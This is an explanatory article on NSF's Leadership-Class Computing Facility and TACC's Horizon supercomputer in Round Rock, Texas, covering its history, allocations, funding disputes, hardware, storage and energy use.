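# The Horizon Supercomputer and the NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility

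## What the facility is, who runs it and who can use it

The Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF) is a national research facility in the United States that gives scientists time on very large computers, along with the storage, software and expert help they need to use them. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, is paying $457 million to build it. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) at the University of Texas at Austin leads the project. The facility's main computer, Horizon, opened to a first group of users on 17 November 2026.

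TACC has served outside researchers since 2001. Before Horizon, it had a staff of more than 200 and ran about 20,000 servers, which about 3,000 projects used each year, according to Stanzione (2026) in *An Update on the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*. Dan Stanzione is TACC's executive director and heads the LCCF project. In a typical year, 85 to 90 percent of TACC's money comes from outside the university, most of it from federal agencies.

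### The facility and the machine

Horizon is a single supercomputer in a rented data hall in Round Rock, just north of Austin. The LCCF is the whole NSF project, which also includes an archive, software, user support, training and four partner centers in other states. Yarbrough (2026), in *Horizon Opens to Early Users*, calls Horizon the "centerpiece" of the facility, and Stanzione's slides label it the first LCCF system, which leaves room for a second. The names are easy to mix up. In July 2024, UT News merged the center, the project and the computer when it wrote that NSF had selected TACC "as the nation's Leadership-Class Computing Facility".

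Part of Horizon is already in use, but the facility's construction schedule runs for 34 months from July 2024, with formal acceptance in fiscal year 2027.

A node is one server of a supercomputer, with its own processors and memory. A fast network connects the nodes so that thousands of them can work on one problem. A central processing unit (CPU) is a processor that can run almost any program. A graphics processing unit (GPU) does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once, which suits AI and simulations that programmers have rewritten for GPUs. Supercomputer speed is measured in petaflops, and one petaflops is 10^15 arithmetic operations per second on non-whole numbers. Horizon's GPU part, which has about 4,000 GPUs, is now open. Its CPU part, which will have about 4,750 nodes, is due in early 2027.

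### From a call for proposals to a construction award

The project began with an NSF call for proposals, *Towards a Leadership-Class Computing Facility* (2017). NSF's largest machine at the time was Blue Waters, at the University of Illinois. For Phase 1, the agency offered $60 million for a successor that would run research programs to completion two to three times as fast. Applicants also had to plan for a Phase 2 system, at least ten times faster than the first by the same measure, and for a building to hold it. NSF promised to support only the start of this planning, and it reserved the right to stop after any unsatisfactory yearly review.

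TACC won the competition. In July 2018 the National Science Board, which governs NSF, authorized the purchase of Frontera, the Phase 1 machine, along with money to plan Phase 2. Frontera went into service in 2019.

"Leadership-class" refers to the kind of problem a machine can take on, not to a fixed threshold in petaflops. In its budget request for fiscal 2024, NSF (2023) described the purpose as supporting all research "that requires the largest and most computationally intensive capabilities", where the discoveries would otherwise be impossible. A leadership-class machine need not be the fastest in the country, and the Department of Energy has bigger ones. In *TACC Adds New Details to Vision for Leadership-Class Computing Facility*, Dubrow (2022) reported Stanzione's argument for a separate NSF facility, which is that the LCCF has a broader mission and supports a wider range of programs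 than the department's centers, and that it can concentrate on science more than commercial cloud providers can.

NSF had for decades bought one supercomputer at a time, but in its 2017 call it made a practical argument for funding a long-lived facility. A supercomputer lasts perhaps five years, while buildings, power lines, cooling plant and especially experienced staff last much longer, so an agency that funds only the machine repeatedly puts the rest at risk. Adapting a large simulation program to new hardware also takes years, and researchers will hesitate to start if they can't tell whether NSF will have a suitable machine when they finish. A long-lived computing center can also commit to supporting telescopes and particle detectors that will produce data for decades.

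NSF intends to support the facility for ten years but has not guaranteed it. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) sets out a plan to support operations for five years, with a possible renewal for another five, all subject to the availability of funds. A study by the National Academies or a similar outside body is to inform any decision about what happens after year ten.

After Frontera, and before the construction award, the project went through the design process that NSF requires of every major facility, with a review by outside experts at the end of each stage. The first panel, in June 2020, examined a conceptual design that did not yet assume a site. The second, in January 2022, judged whether TACC had a credible cost estimate, a nearly final definition of the project and a mature enough analysis of its risks for NSF to present a budget figure to Congress. A third panel reviewed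 the final design in April 2023 and recommended going ahead. The National Science Board passed a resolution in favor of construction that November, and the NSF director authorized it in December. NSF made the award in July 2024, seven years after the original call.

### The partners and the other parts

Four Distributed Science Centers make up the part of the facility outside Texas. Their tasks differ a good deal:

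| Center | Task within the LCCF |
|---|---|
| Atlanta University Center Consortium (four historically Black institutions) | Training, and routes into careers in large-scale computing |
| National Center for Supercomputing Applications, University of Illinois | Trying out new types of processor for AI |
| Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | Data-intensive computing, and mirror copies of published data archives |
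| San Diego Supercomputer Center | Machine learning and the analysis of instrument data within research workflows; ways to widen access |

According to Dubrow, Pittsburgh is also to look after protected data, such as records restricted by privacy rules, and San Diego is to build test systems for instruments that produce exabytes of data (an exabyte is 10^18 bytes). The wording of San Diego's other task has changed with the political climate. In *Leadership-Class Computing Facility (LCCF)*, the project's chapter in NSF's request for fiscal 2026, the center was to find methods to "democratize access"; a year later the phrase was "expand merit-based access". These centers are less far along than Horizon, since in April 2026 NSF planned to start buying their equipment that year.

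Sources give different numbers of partners because they define "partner" differently. Antypas (2023), in slides for NSF, listed five sites (presumably TACC and the four centers) and 27 academic partners. TACC's *New Heights* lists six partners: the four centers, Ohio State University and Cornell University. When construction began, NSF said Ohio State would improve the software that moves data between nodes over the fast network. Cornell helps with workforce training.

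Two more parts of the facility, an archive and a visitor center, are at TACC itself. The archive, Ranch, stores data that researchers are not currently computing on. TACC planned the 2006 version for about one petabyte and the 2018 version for a hundred. The new version, in production since 2025, has a capacity of one exabyte (1,000 petabytes), according to TACC's *Opening The Future of Science*. TACC's *NSF Leadership-Class Computing Facility* still describes the visitor center in the future tense, with exhibits and events for schools and the public. NSF also wants the facility to offer services that a conventional supercomputer center handles badly, including interactive work, in which a person steers the computation as it runs, and immediate access during emergencies.

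### The applications that shaped the design

TACC recruited research teams whose real programs would guide Horizon's design and later be used to check the result, because a supercomputer can score well on standard tests and still disappoint its users. TACC calls these programs Characteristic Science Applications.

Recruitment of application teams began in early 2021. TACC's *Call for Leadership-Class Computing Facility Application Partners* asked each team for a program and a "grand challenge" problem in its field that existing machines could not handle routinely. TACC judged the entries on scientific significance, on whether they added to the range of programs the facility would have to serve, and on whether the time was right to attempt the problem. NSF's *Leadership-Class Computing Facility Application Team Partners*, a letter inviting researchers to apply, asked for a range of numerical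 methods and fields. Chosen teams received $120,000 to $150,000 for the first year and help from a TACC specialist.

NSF's budget documents put the number of such teams at 21, while TACC put it at 11 in July 2026. Both figures fit the program's design, which was to shrink at each stage. The call anticipated 10 to 15 funded teams during the design years and 6 to 10 during construction. TACC started with 21, and the construction target also rose. WIPAC's *IceCube among 21 scientific codes selected for new high-performance software improvement program*, from the Wisconsin center behind the IceCube neutrino detector at the South Pole, says that 10 to 15 teams would go on to the construction phase, a range that includes TACC's later figure of 11.

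One of the teams, Yifeng Cui of the San Diego Supercomputer Center and colleagues, calculates how strongly earthquakes are likely to shake the ground across California over the next 50 years. The team runs about a million jobs for each of more than 1,000 sites. The present maps capture shaking at up to one cycle per second, and the team wants to use Horizon to reach two and higher. Low buildings respond to faster shaking than tall ones, so this would bring the maps closer to the scale of individual houses, which is what insurers and writers of building codes need.

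In another, Feliciano Giustino's group at UT Austin develops EPW, a program that computes how electrons interact with crystal vibrations, one of the mechanisms behind superconductivity. The group spent three years moving EPW from CPUs to GPUs. Giustino reports a 30-fold speed-up on Vista, a smaller AI-oriented machine that TACC installed in 2024 as a bridge to Horizon.

Stanzione calls the applications TACC's acceptance tests, and their teams are among Horizon's early users. The applications are a more demanding check than a standard benchmark because a real program exercises the network, memory and storage together. But TACC has paid these teams to improve their programs for this kind of hardware, and EPW shows how much that work can achieve even before a program runs on Horizon. Comparing the new program on Horizon with the old one on Frontera would therefore measure the rewriting as well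 as the machine. A research group that has not had three years to rewrite its software should expect a smaller improvement.

### Who gets time, and how much

Researchers get time on Horizon through an allocation, a grant of computing time to a project. Under TACC's *LCCF Allocations*, any US researcher can apply to do open research, meaning work that will lead to a publicly available publication. The head of a project is normally a faculty member or research scientist at an American academic institution, who can add students and other collaborators. Graduate students generally cannot apply on their own unless they hold an NSF or Frontera fellowship. Museums, schoolteachers and American companies can also apply, as can federal laboratory staff who lack adequate machines of their own. Companies must publish too. Foreign researchers may take part if US colleagues contribute substantially to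 the ideas.

The main way to get time on Horizon so far has been through large early-user awards, which last six months. TACC took applications for them from April to June 2026. Applicants needed peer-reviewed research funding, a program ready to run at scale and a convincing reason why a smaller computer would not be enough. A panel of academic researchers ranks such proposals on merit, TACC's staff check that they are technically feasible, and NSF gives final approval. The highest-ranked projects get close to what they requested, while lower-ranked ones get much less.

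Awards range from 125,000 to 500,000 service units. One unit buys an hour on one CPU and two GPUs, which is half of a physical node; TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) accordingly counts 1,000 GPU nodes where the allocation rules count 2,000. Spread evenly over six months, the smallest award would keep about 57 GPUs busy day and night, and the largest about 228, or 6 percent of those installed. (TACC puts the largest at nearly 5 percent of the full system's *yearly* capacity. By its own definition of the unit, the GPU part alone supplies 17.5 million units in a year, and half a million is under 3 percent of that.)

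Other ways to get time on Horizon are opening or still to come. People who do not qualify as faculty or postdocs may be able to get a small "Explore" allocation through ACCESS, the NSF program that allocates time on many academic computers. Another route is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal effort to give academic AI researchers computing power and data. TACC mentions Horizon projects through NAIRR in its rules but does not name a fixed share for them. A researcher can lead a Horizon project through NAIRR or through TACC's own call, but not both.

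In TACC's *The Future of Frontera and Horizon*, Stanzione promised users a call for applications "across all tracks" for 2027. The likely model is Frontera's allocation system, described in TACC's *Allocations*. It offered smaller awards for teams whose programs were not yet ready for the largest scale, awards of up to three years for big collaborations, and short trials. At least 80 percent of Frontera's capacity was for researchers around the country.

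Early access is of little use to a group whose program runs only on CPUs. TACC planned to close Frontera's job queues on 30 September 2026, months before Horizon's CPU nodes would be ready. Stanzione acknowledged the gap and pointed these users to the CPU nodes of three other TACC machines, Vista, Stampede3 and Lonestar6, for the meantime.

Users with an allocation still have to wait for time on a machine. They submit jobs, each requesting a number of nodes for a certain time, and the jobs wait until nodes are free. On TACC's four largest systems before Horizon, Stanzione counts 477 new jobs an hour, around the clock, and those systems are effectively always full. Users complain most about the wait, and the 48-hour limit on any single job is also among their top five complaints. Stanzione calculates that TACC would have to run 23,000 jobs at once, on 80,000 servers costing $2 billion, to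 eliminate the wait. The 23,000 figure is an upper bound because it assumes that every job runs for the full 48 hours, which many will not. Even a fraction of that capacity would be far beyond TACC's budget.

Horizon also limits each job to 48 hours, so a simulation that needs a month has to save its state at least every two days, stop, and continue as a new job. The largest GPU job the queues normally accept uses 256 nodes, about a quarter of the GPU nodes. Jobs do not always start in the order they arrive, because the scheduling software gives somewhat higher priority to people who have not run anything recently and sometimes leaves nodes idle until enough are free for a large job that would otherwise never start.

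## What it costs and how the funding nearly failed

NSF has authorized $457.45 million to build the LCCF. The sum is a ceiling, and NSF measures any later increase against it, according to *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The money pays for Horizon and its data hall, software, the visitor center and equipment for the partner centers. The partners' shares are probably small. The Pittsburgh center gets $5 million, about 1 percent of the total, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Construction Begun on Leadership-Class Computing Facility*.

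NSF had expected to pay more. In its fiscal 2024 request, it estimated the total at $520 million to $620 million, depending on how TACC acquired a data center. At the time, TACC preferred to rent space but might still have built on its own campus. A year later, NSF's planned yearly requests still added up to $520 million, about $63 million more than the authorized figure.

Several costs fall outside the ceiling. NSF had spent $16 million on design by the end of fiscal 2022, and it pays separately for its own audits of construction projects. The largest excluded cost is running the facility, which NSF estimates at about $40 million a year. Design, construction and the intended ten years of operation would together cost roughly $870 million. NSF expects to pay nothing to close the facility, because the data hall would go back to its owner and the university would keep the computer. But if a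 supercomputer lasts about five years, as NSF assumed in 2017, the facility would also need a new one for the second half of that decade, and $40 million a year would cover little of its cost at present prices.

### Would renting be cheaper?

Stanzione estimates that replacing TACC's computers with commercial cloud services would cost UT $400 million to $500 million a year. The figure covers everything TACC ran before Horizon. It depends on those machines being busy almost all the time, because a cloud customer can stop renting computers it isn't using, while an owner still pays for them.

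TACC supplies about seven billion core-hours a year, a core-hour being one hour's use of one core, or processing unit, in a CPU. The estimate therefore implies a cloud price of 6 to 7 cents per core-hour. TACC's income in 2025 was about $100 million, or 1.4 cents per core-hour. This comparison is rough, since some of that income went to building Horizon, which was not yet supplying any hours, while TACC had bought most of its working machines in earlier years.

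*Horizon*, a later set of slides (Stanzione, 2026), lists Amazon's price for 1,024 GPUs in a more tightly linked version of similar hardware as about $10,000 an hour, or nearly $10 per GPU-hour. At that rate, running Horizon's 4,000 GPUs around the clock would cost about $340 million a year. Spreading Horizon's whole construction budget over five years and adding operations gives about $131 million a year, which also covers the CPU part, the storage and the partner centers. Renting the GPUs would be cheaper only if the price fell below $3.75 per GPU-hour or researchers used them less than 40 percent of the time. A customer who wanted 4,000 GPUs for years could presumably negotiate a discount, but would need a steep one to match Horizon's cost.

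Stanzione's estimate is a plausible price for replacing the whole TACC service, but the claim that UT would have to pay it is weak. Researchers at more than 400 institutions use TACC, and the university would have no reason to buy cloud time for all of them. They also use the machines free of charge, and would surely run fewer jobs if they had to pay by the hour.

### The construction account and its rules

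The construction money comes from NSF's Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction (MREFC) account. NSF's *Major Research Equipment and Facilities Construction Account (MREFC)* states that the account covers buying, building and commissioning large facilities. Money for design and operations comes from the agency's main research account, so the LCCF's running costs, unlike its construction costs, will compete with research grants for money.

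Since 2008 NSF has had a "No Cost Overrun" policy for these projects. The cost estimate must include contingency, a reserve large enough to cover foreseeable risks. If costs rise by more than the contingency, the project has to build less than planned. NSF considers a larger budget only if further cuts would do too much harm to the science. In that case, the part of NSF that sponsors the project must pay the first 10 percent of the increase from its research money.

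NSF bears the risk of events that a project could not have foreseen or controlled, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. The NSF director can release up to $10 million for such events to a project of the LCCF's size, and the National Science Board must approve anything above that.

### The emergency money that never arrived

In fiscal 2023, which began on 1 October 2022, Congress started labeling the construction account as emergency spending. The label let Congress spend more than the legal caps allowed, and both parties had agreed to use it. But under a 1985 budget law, the money becomes available only if the president also designates it as emergency spending.

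On 15 March 2025 President Trump signed the spending law for the rest of fiscal 2025, which gave NSF's construction account $234 million. NSF had requested $300 million, including $154 million for the LCCF. On 24 March Trump sent Congress a list of the emergency items he accepted. He left out 11 of the 27, including the construction account, so NSF could not spend any of the $234 million.

Trump wrote to Congress that it had "improperly designated" the items and that he did not believe the added spending was "truly for emergency needs", according to his letter quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The leaders of the Senate Appropriations Committee, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Patty Murray, objected. Zhang (2025) reports in *NSF Construction Budget Defunded as Trump Challenges ‘Emergency’ Spending* that they wrote to the White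 House budget office that the law "has always been interpreted to give the president a binary choice" between accepting all of the emergency items and accepting none. They considered his selection illegal and warned that it also put the rest of the emergency money at risk.

Trump had a point about the emergency label, because NSF had been planning this computer since 2017 and nothing about it was an emergency. But the senators objected to his accepting some of the items and rejecting others, and whether a president may do that is a separate question.

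A second threat came in May, when the administration proposed cutting NSF's budget for the following year by more than half, citing waste and the national debt. Stanzione told Axios' *Scoop* that the new facility "could potentially just stay a shell". He said that the project had received nearly $100 million in fiscal 2025, but that he was worried about the year after. TACC was having to tell its suppliers that it might not be able to pay for its orders.

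To help cover the missing $234 million, NSF asked the budget office that same month for permission to use construction money left over from earlier years. The office agreed in June. NSF moved $108.86 million, of which $69.42 million went to the LCCF, according to GAO. Nearly all of the $108.86 million came from a project to modernize the McMurdo research station in Antarctica. NSF had cut that project from six buildings to one after pandemic costs and then a contractor's failures, including a foundation laid in the wrong place. The LCCF's rescue was partly luck, because the McMurdo project's problems had left money unspent. Even so, the $69.42 million was less than half of what NSF had requested for the LCCF that year.

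### The money since then

NSF's detailed request for fiscal 2026, dated 30 May 2025, was much better for the LCCF than Stanzione had feared. NSF proposed cutting its own budget by 57 percent but asked for $201 million for the LCCF, four-fifths of the construction account. It presented the facility as a way to advance American "dominance in AI".

But the request would have cut funding for the people who would use the machine. The budget of NSF's computing directorate, which oversees the LCCF, would have fallen from $989 million to $346 million. If the directorate also had to cover the $40 million a year for operations, that expense would have taken 12 percent of its budget instead of 4 percent.

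Congress rejected most of the cuts. It gave NSF $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, more than twice the administration's request, and gave the construction account the full $251 million requested. A Senate committee had proposed $350 million. In November 2025, when TACC began installing Horizon, officials told Axios that the project was going "full steam ahead" (*University of Texas beefs up supercomputing*).

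| Fiscal year | NSF's request for the LCCF | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $93 million | Construction award in July 2024, with $51 million committed at first |
| 2025 | $154 million | The account's $234 million unavailable; $69.42 million in older funds moved to the LCCF |
| 2026 | $201 million | $251 million enacted for the whole account, as requested |
| 2027 | $81.45 million | House subcommittee bill with $7 billion for all of NSF |

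The $51 million figure comes from HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *Construction for the Leadership Class Computing Facility*. In February 2026 The Daily Texan, UT's student newspaper, reported that the project had received $247 million so far and would get $72 million in fiscal 2026. These numbers fit the budget requests if the 2027 money is the last installment. Subtracting $201 million and $81.45 million from the authorized total leaves $175 million for fiscal 2024 and 2025, and adding the $72 million gives $247 million. If so, the $72 million was only the first part of the 2026 money.

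The project cannot reach its authorized total without the 2027 request. On 30 April 2026, the House subcommittee responsible for NSF took up a bill with $7 billion for the agency, compared with about $4 billion in the president's request, according to *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* by FABBS, an association of behavioral and brain science societies. FABBS describes the $7 billion as a 20 percent cut from the year before. That total covers the whole agency and does not determine the LCCF's share. FABBS also mentions the "recent removal" of the National Science Board, which would have to approve a large increase in the LCCF's budget.

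### What the auditors found

GAO's report came out in February 2026, but its figures describe the project in July 2025, a year into construction. By then the LCCF was 27 percent complete, within its authorized cost and with no cuts in scope. Uncertainty over funding had delayed major purchases until fiscal 2026, but NSF did not expect the delay to have serious effects later. In May, the month of Stanzione's warning, an outside panel had found that the project was likely to finish on time and on budget, according to NSF's 2027 request.

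The project's estimated risk exposure, a measure of what might still go wrong, rose from $63.4 million to $71.6 million in July 2025. GAO attributes the increase to factors including uncertain funding and changing market conditions.

The price of the memory for Horizon's CPU part then rose from $9.5 million to $95 million in eight months, according to Stanzione's slides of August 2026. The increase is larger than the entire risk exposure of the year before and almost a fifth of the authorized cost. Demand from AI companies caused it. Stanzione estimates that the four biggest buyers will spend $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, whereas the whole world spent about $100 billion on servers in 2020.

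TACC signed its final agreements for Horizon's main components in 2025, which may have protected it from some of the increase, but Stanzione complains that suppliers now change their prices after taking an order. He writes that the LCCF was TACC's first NSF project with a contingency budget and adds, "We needed it." GAO found the project within its budget before the increase, so its finding is weak evidence that the CPU part will arrive complete and at the planned cost.

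### Why Horizon opened late

Construction of the LCCF is due to end in the spring of 2027, with another year in reserve. GAO gives March 2028 as the completion date because it adds whatever is left of that reserve to the current forecast. Its date is therefore closer to a deadline than to a prediction, and does not mean that the project is running a year late.

Horizon itself missed its spring 2026 target for entering production, or regular service. When construction began in July 2024, NSF expected operations to start during 2026. TACC gave the spring target in *Horizon*, a web page about the start of installation. Another version of the page gives fall 2026, and only for Phase One, the GPU part. The machine opened on 17 November to early users only, and eight days later TACC's user guide still described full production as being in the future.

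The later slip past spring must have causes other than the budget dispute, though the delayed purchases cannot have helped. TACC promised the spring date as installation began in November 2025, months after NSF had found the replacement money, and by then it already knew about the delayed purchases. Stanzione's August slides document several other causes.

One was a shortage of ordinary parts such as fuses, hoses and pipe fittings, which the boom in data centers has made as hard to get as processors. A single missing part can hold up a project for months. When TACC needed flanges for the pipes under the floor, a supplier had 20,000 at ten in the morning and none by noon, with a four-month wait for more. TACC rented chillers to make up for other missing parts.

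The cooling equipment was also new. Each GPU rack has a rear door that removes heat, and these doors were the first of their kind from Dell, the rack supplier. Installing 28 of them took ten weeks. By 10 August TACC had all 4,000 GPUs on the floor, but only 3,072 had passed their tests. Because of cooling problems, it also still had to wipe some file systems before the machine could go into production.

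## The machine and its data center in Round Rock

The part of Horizon now in use fills 28 racks, each with 36 servers. Dell builds the servers and racks, and NVIDIA supplies the chips and the network. VAST Data supplies the storage that the GPU and CPU parts will share.

### Two kinds of node

A GPU node is one Dell server with four of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs and two of its Grace CPUs. Each GPU has 185 GiB of very fast memory (a GiB is about 7 percent more than a gigabyte), and each CPU has 478 GiB of slower memory. Direct connections called NVLink carry about 300 gigabytes a second each way between any two GPUs in the server. Data for other servers goes through two network ports, which carry 100 gigabytes a second each. A program therefore runs best if the GPUs that exchange the most data are in the same server.

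NVIDIA also sells a version in which NVLink joins all 72 GPUs in a rack. TACC chose servers that join only four, which, as Stanzione points out, allowed it to put 144 GPUs in each rack. The disadvantage of this design is greatest for AI, because GPUs running a model too big for one server's GPU memory have to exchange data over the slower network.

| | GPU node (in use) | CPU node (due early 2027) |
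|---|---|---|
| Processors | Four Blackwell GPUs, two 72-core Grace CPUs | Two 88-core Vera CPUs |
| Memory | 740 GiB on the GPUs, 956 GiB on the CPUs | 768 GB |
| Network | Two ports at 800 gigabits a second | 400 gigabits a second |
| Racks | 28, with 36 nodes each | 66, with 72 nodes each |
| Total nodes | 1,008 | 4,752 |
| Power per rack | 215 kW | Just over 100 kW |

Horizon has 4,032 GPUs, according to a summary of TACC's slides by Glenn Lockwood of VAST Data, though TACC usually rounds the number to 4,000. TACC counts each server as two nodes, which Stanzione (2025), in *What's on the Horizon*, presents as a partial remedy for the rising price of nodes. A GPU node costs about $120,000, whereas for 20 years TACC paid $6,000 to $8,000 per node. He expects longer waits because the same money now buys far fewer nodes and large programs run best when they have whole nodes to themselves.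 For small jobs, TACC has a queue in which users can request one to three GPUs and share the server.

The CPU nodes will use Vera, the successor to Grace. TACC expects each node to be more than three times as fast as one of Frontera's, partly because its memory can deliver 2.4 terabytes a second. Many simulations spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, so memory speed matters as much to them as arithmetic speed. Frontera had 8,368 CPU nodes, so Horizon's CPU nodes should have at least 1.7 times the total capacity of Frontera's. Groups that cannot use GPUs would gain about that much, far less than the tenfold increase TACC advertises for Horizon as a whole. This is a projection, since TACC's user guide does not yet give Vera's clock rate.

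### Why Horizon has two parts

By TACC's peak figures, a GPU rack does nearly three times as much high-precision arithmetic per kilowatt as a CPU rack. A machine with only GPUs would therefore be cheaper to run, but many researchers could not use it. In *Shaping the Future of Computational Science*, an interview by the New Jersey research network NJEdge, Stanzione estimates that 65 percent of TACC's users can now use GPUs, up from about 40 percent five or six years earlier.

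GPUs work well for training AI and simulating how molecules move. CPUs are better for programs in which each step depends on the last, or in which different data need different instructions. They also suit large old programs that nobody has the money to rewrite.

Even a program written for GPUs may not use a GPU's full capacity. When TACC tested Amber, a molecular simulation program, on an earlier NVIDIA GPU, running two simulations at once improved the overall speed by a factor of 1.2.

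TACC charges 2 service units for an hour on a GPU node and will charge 0.3 for an hour on a CPU node. A program therefore has to run nearly seven times as fast on a GPU node to use fewer service units there. TACC may change these rates according to demand.

### How a large job runs

Suppose a team wants to simulate an earthquake on 256 GPU nodes, the most a job can normally use. The team first copies its data to Horizon's shared storage, which every node can read. When the job starts, the program divides the region into 1,024 blocks, one for each GPU, and each GPU calculates how the ground in its block moves during a fraction of a second.

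Seismic waves cross from one block to the next, so the GPUs then exchange the values along the edges of their blocks. They use NVLink within a server and InfiniBand, NVIDIA's supercomputer network, between servers. Then they calculate the next fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats thousands of times. The program periodically saves its state. The GPUs in such a job have about 200 terabytes of memory combined. Storage that can write 8 terabytes a second could save all of it in 25 seconds if nobody else were writing.

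No GPU can start the next step until its neighbors' values arrive, so one congested link can eventually hold up all 1,024 GPUs. AI training can stall in the same way, because the GPUs must regularly combine their results. To avoid this congestion, TACC gave the switch in each GPU rack 72 links to the servers and 72 equally fast links to a second layer of switches, which connects the racks. In principle, every node can send data at full speed at the same time.

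The CPU part will have a similar network of its own. TACC saved money on the connection between the two parts, which can carry only about 5 percent of what the GPU nodes could send together. Stanzione expects jobs to use both parts at once rarely, if ever.

In August 2026 Stanzione reported that the settings of the communication software could change performance tenfold on large jobs. Good performance is hard to get partly because data on a GPU node can be in any of six separate memories, four on the GPUs and two on the CPUs. He had shown how data placement affects speed a year earlier on a simpler node, using a short Python program that multiplies two large tables of numbers. The program took 2 seconds in its original form, 1.3 seconds with automatic memory management turned on, and 1 second when it created the data directly in GPU memory.

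TACC depends heavily on NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, both kinds of CPU, the network and the compilers that TACC recommends. To limit this dependence, TACC installs a second compiler and two versions of the software that passes messages between nodes. Stanzione says one of these versions, MVAPICH, helps "keep the vendors honest". It comes from the project's partners at Ohio State.

### Storage without disks

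Horizon's main storage uses only flash memory, with no hard disks. Stanzione explained why in *How TACC Pushed Supercomputing Toward an IO-First Architecture* (Prickett, 2025), an interview that VAST published. Frontera's temporary storage once held nearly two billion files, most of them small, and a hard disk must move a mechanical arm to reach each one. The servers that keep track of files were an even bigger weakness, since a single user could overload one and stall the whole machine. TACC spent nearly a quarter of the system's budget on storage to avoid these problems.

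Official descriptions differ on the storage's capacity and speed. In the launch announcement of 17 November 2026, Yarbrough gives 400 petabytes and a read speed of more than 12 terabytes a second. TACC's user guide, dated 25 November, lists "up to 200PB" and more than 8 terabytes a second in one table, but about 400 petabytes in another. The guide's 8 may be the write speed, because Stanzione's slides give 8 terabytes a second for writing and 16 for reading. If so, the announced 12 is three-quarters of the planned read speed. The 200 petabytes may be the amount in service. In August TACC had installed all 400 but tested only 100.

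TACC may delete files from scratch, Horizon's main work area, after ten days without access, and it does not back them up. Researchers therefore have to move results they want to keep to other storage, such as the Ranch archive. Prickett writes that users' data is "persistent" and that they do not need to copy it before a job, but this holds only for data already on Horizon and in regular use.

### Vista and the move to Arm

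Frontera and TACC's earlier large machines used x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Grace and Vera are Arm processors, a type long common in phones. An x86 program will not run directly on an Arm chip, so users have to recompile it from source code. This can be quick for a program in standard C or Fortran, but it is harder if the program contains instructions written by hand for Intel chips or depends on Intel's mathematical software. TACC recommends NVIDIA's mathematical libraries as a replacement, but it is still working out how to use them with MATLAB, Python and R. If a company sells only an x86 version of its software, it has to supply an Arm version.

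Users could make this change ahead of time on Vista, TACC's first system with an Arm main processor, according to TACC's *Powering Discoveries*. Vista has 600 nodes that pair a Grace CPU with a GPU from the generation before Blackwell, and 256 nodes with two Grace CPUs. TACC also tested VAST's storage on Vista and later added a rack of Blackwell GPUs to it.

Vista has been a better bridge for users with GPU programs than for those without them. For programs that run on GPUs, it matches Frontera's raw computing power, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication. But Frontera's CPU power is 9.5 times Vista's, according to The Next Platform's *TACC Fires Up “Vista” Bridge To Future “Horizon” Supercomputer*. Groups without GPU programs could test their software on Vista, but it could not replace Frontera for them. They also could not test their software on the Vera chip. Horizon will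 probably be among the first systems to use Vera in large numbers, according to The Next Platform's *TACC’s “Horizon” Supercomputer Sets The Pace For Academic Science* (2025).

### The rented hall

Horizon is on the site of a former Sears call center, which Sabey Data Centers has redeveloped. TACC signed a colocation agreement with Sabey on 30 August 2024, under which it rents space, power and cooling in the company's building. According to NSF, the customized hall covers 32,000 square feet.

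TACC's first choice was to build on its own campus, according to The Daily Texan's *Round Rock facility to house new UT supercomputer* (2024). The existing data center there did not have enough power for Horizon, and Tommy Minyard, who directs TACC's computing systems, said renting would save a few years. Talks with Sabey had begun about two years earlier, but TACC could not sign until NSF's money arrived.

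The hall can power and cool up to 250 kilowatts per cabinet. Horizon's GPU racks need 215 kilowatts, more than the 200 that Sabey Data Centers (2024) advertised for the building in general. Air alone cannot practically remove that much heat from one rack, so liquid flows through the servers to cool the chips, and the rear doors remove heat from the air leaving the rack. With its liquid and door, a GPU rack weighs about 6,000 pounds.

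At full load, the 28 GPU racks draw 6.0 megawatts and the 66 CPU racks will draw at least 6.6. Another 34 racks hold storage, network switches and management equipment, bringing the total to about 13 megawatts, which is TACC's estimate. Frontera used 6 megawatts, about as much as Horizon's GPU racks alone. The first stage of the hall provides 15 megawatts, and TACC can expand it to 20.

TACC rents the hall, so it doesn't control the building, which it shares with Sabey's other customers. It planned to run the machine mostly remotely once the installation was finished. Renting also weakens part of NSF's 2017 case for a long-lived facility, because a private company owns the building, power lines and cooling plant in Round Rock and gets the hall back when NSF's support ends. However, TACC intends to put later LCCF systems in the same hall, so the project could still benefit from these assets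 for as long as it keeps renting.

### Renewable power, water and efficiency

When TACC announced the agreement, it wrote that the campus would offer "low-cost renewable power". Sabey Data Centers' *SDC Austin* advertises low-cost power and a company-wide pledge to reach net-zero emissions by 2029, covering both the fuel Sabey burns and the electricity it buys. It does not name a wind or solar supply for the site. A company can meet such a pledge by buying certificates for renewable power generated elsewhere, so TACC's statement is weak evidence about the electricity Horizon uses.

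*Skybox Old Settlers Planned Unit Development (PUD)*, a City of Round Rock page about another proposed data center, reports that Sabey's site used about 2 million gallons of water in a year, as much as 15 houses. Stanzione compares it to 14 households. But the city took its measurements before Horizon was running, and Sabey lists evaporative cooling among the methods it uses at the site. Removing 13 megawatts of heat entirely by evaporation would take roughly 45 million gallons a year. A new measurement is needed to determine the site's water use with Horizon running, which will depend on how much of Horizon's heat Sabey can remove without evaporating water.

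TACC and UT News both describe Horizon as "up to 6x more energy efficient" but do not name the machine they are comparing it with. If it is Frontera, the obvious candidate, the claim is close to right for Horizon's GPU part but too high for the whole machine. Data Center Dynamics' *TACC's Vista supercomputer in full production and available for use* gives Frontera's speed as 23.52 petaflops, or about 4 petaflops per megawatt. Horizon's GPU part has reached 132 petaflops on the test used to rank supercomputers. If its racks draw their full 6 megawatts, that is 22 petaflops per megawatt, or 5.6 times Frontera's efficiency. Yarbrough gives a projection of 180 petaflops for the complete machine, which would be about 3.5 times Frontera's efficiency at 13 megawatts.

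## What the claims about simulation and AI speed mean

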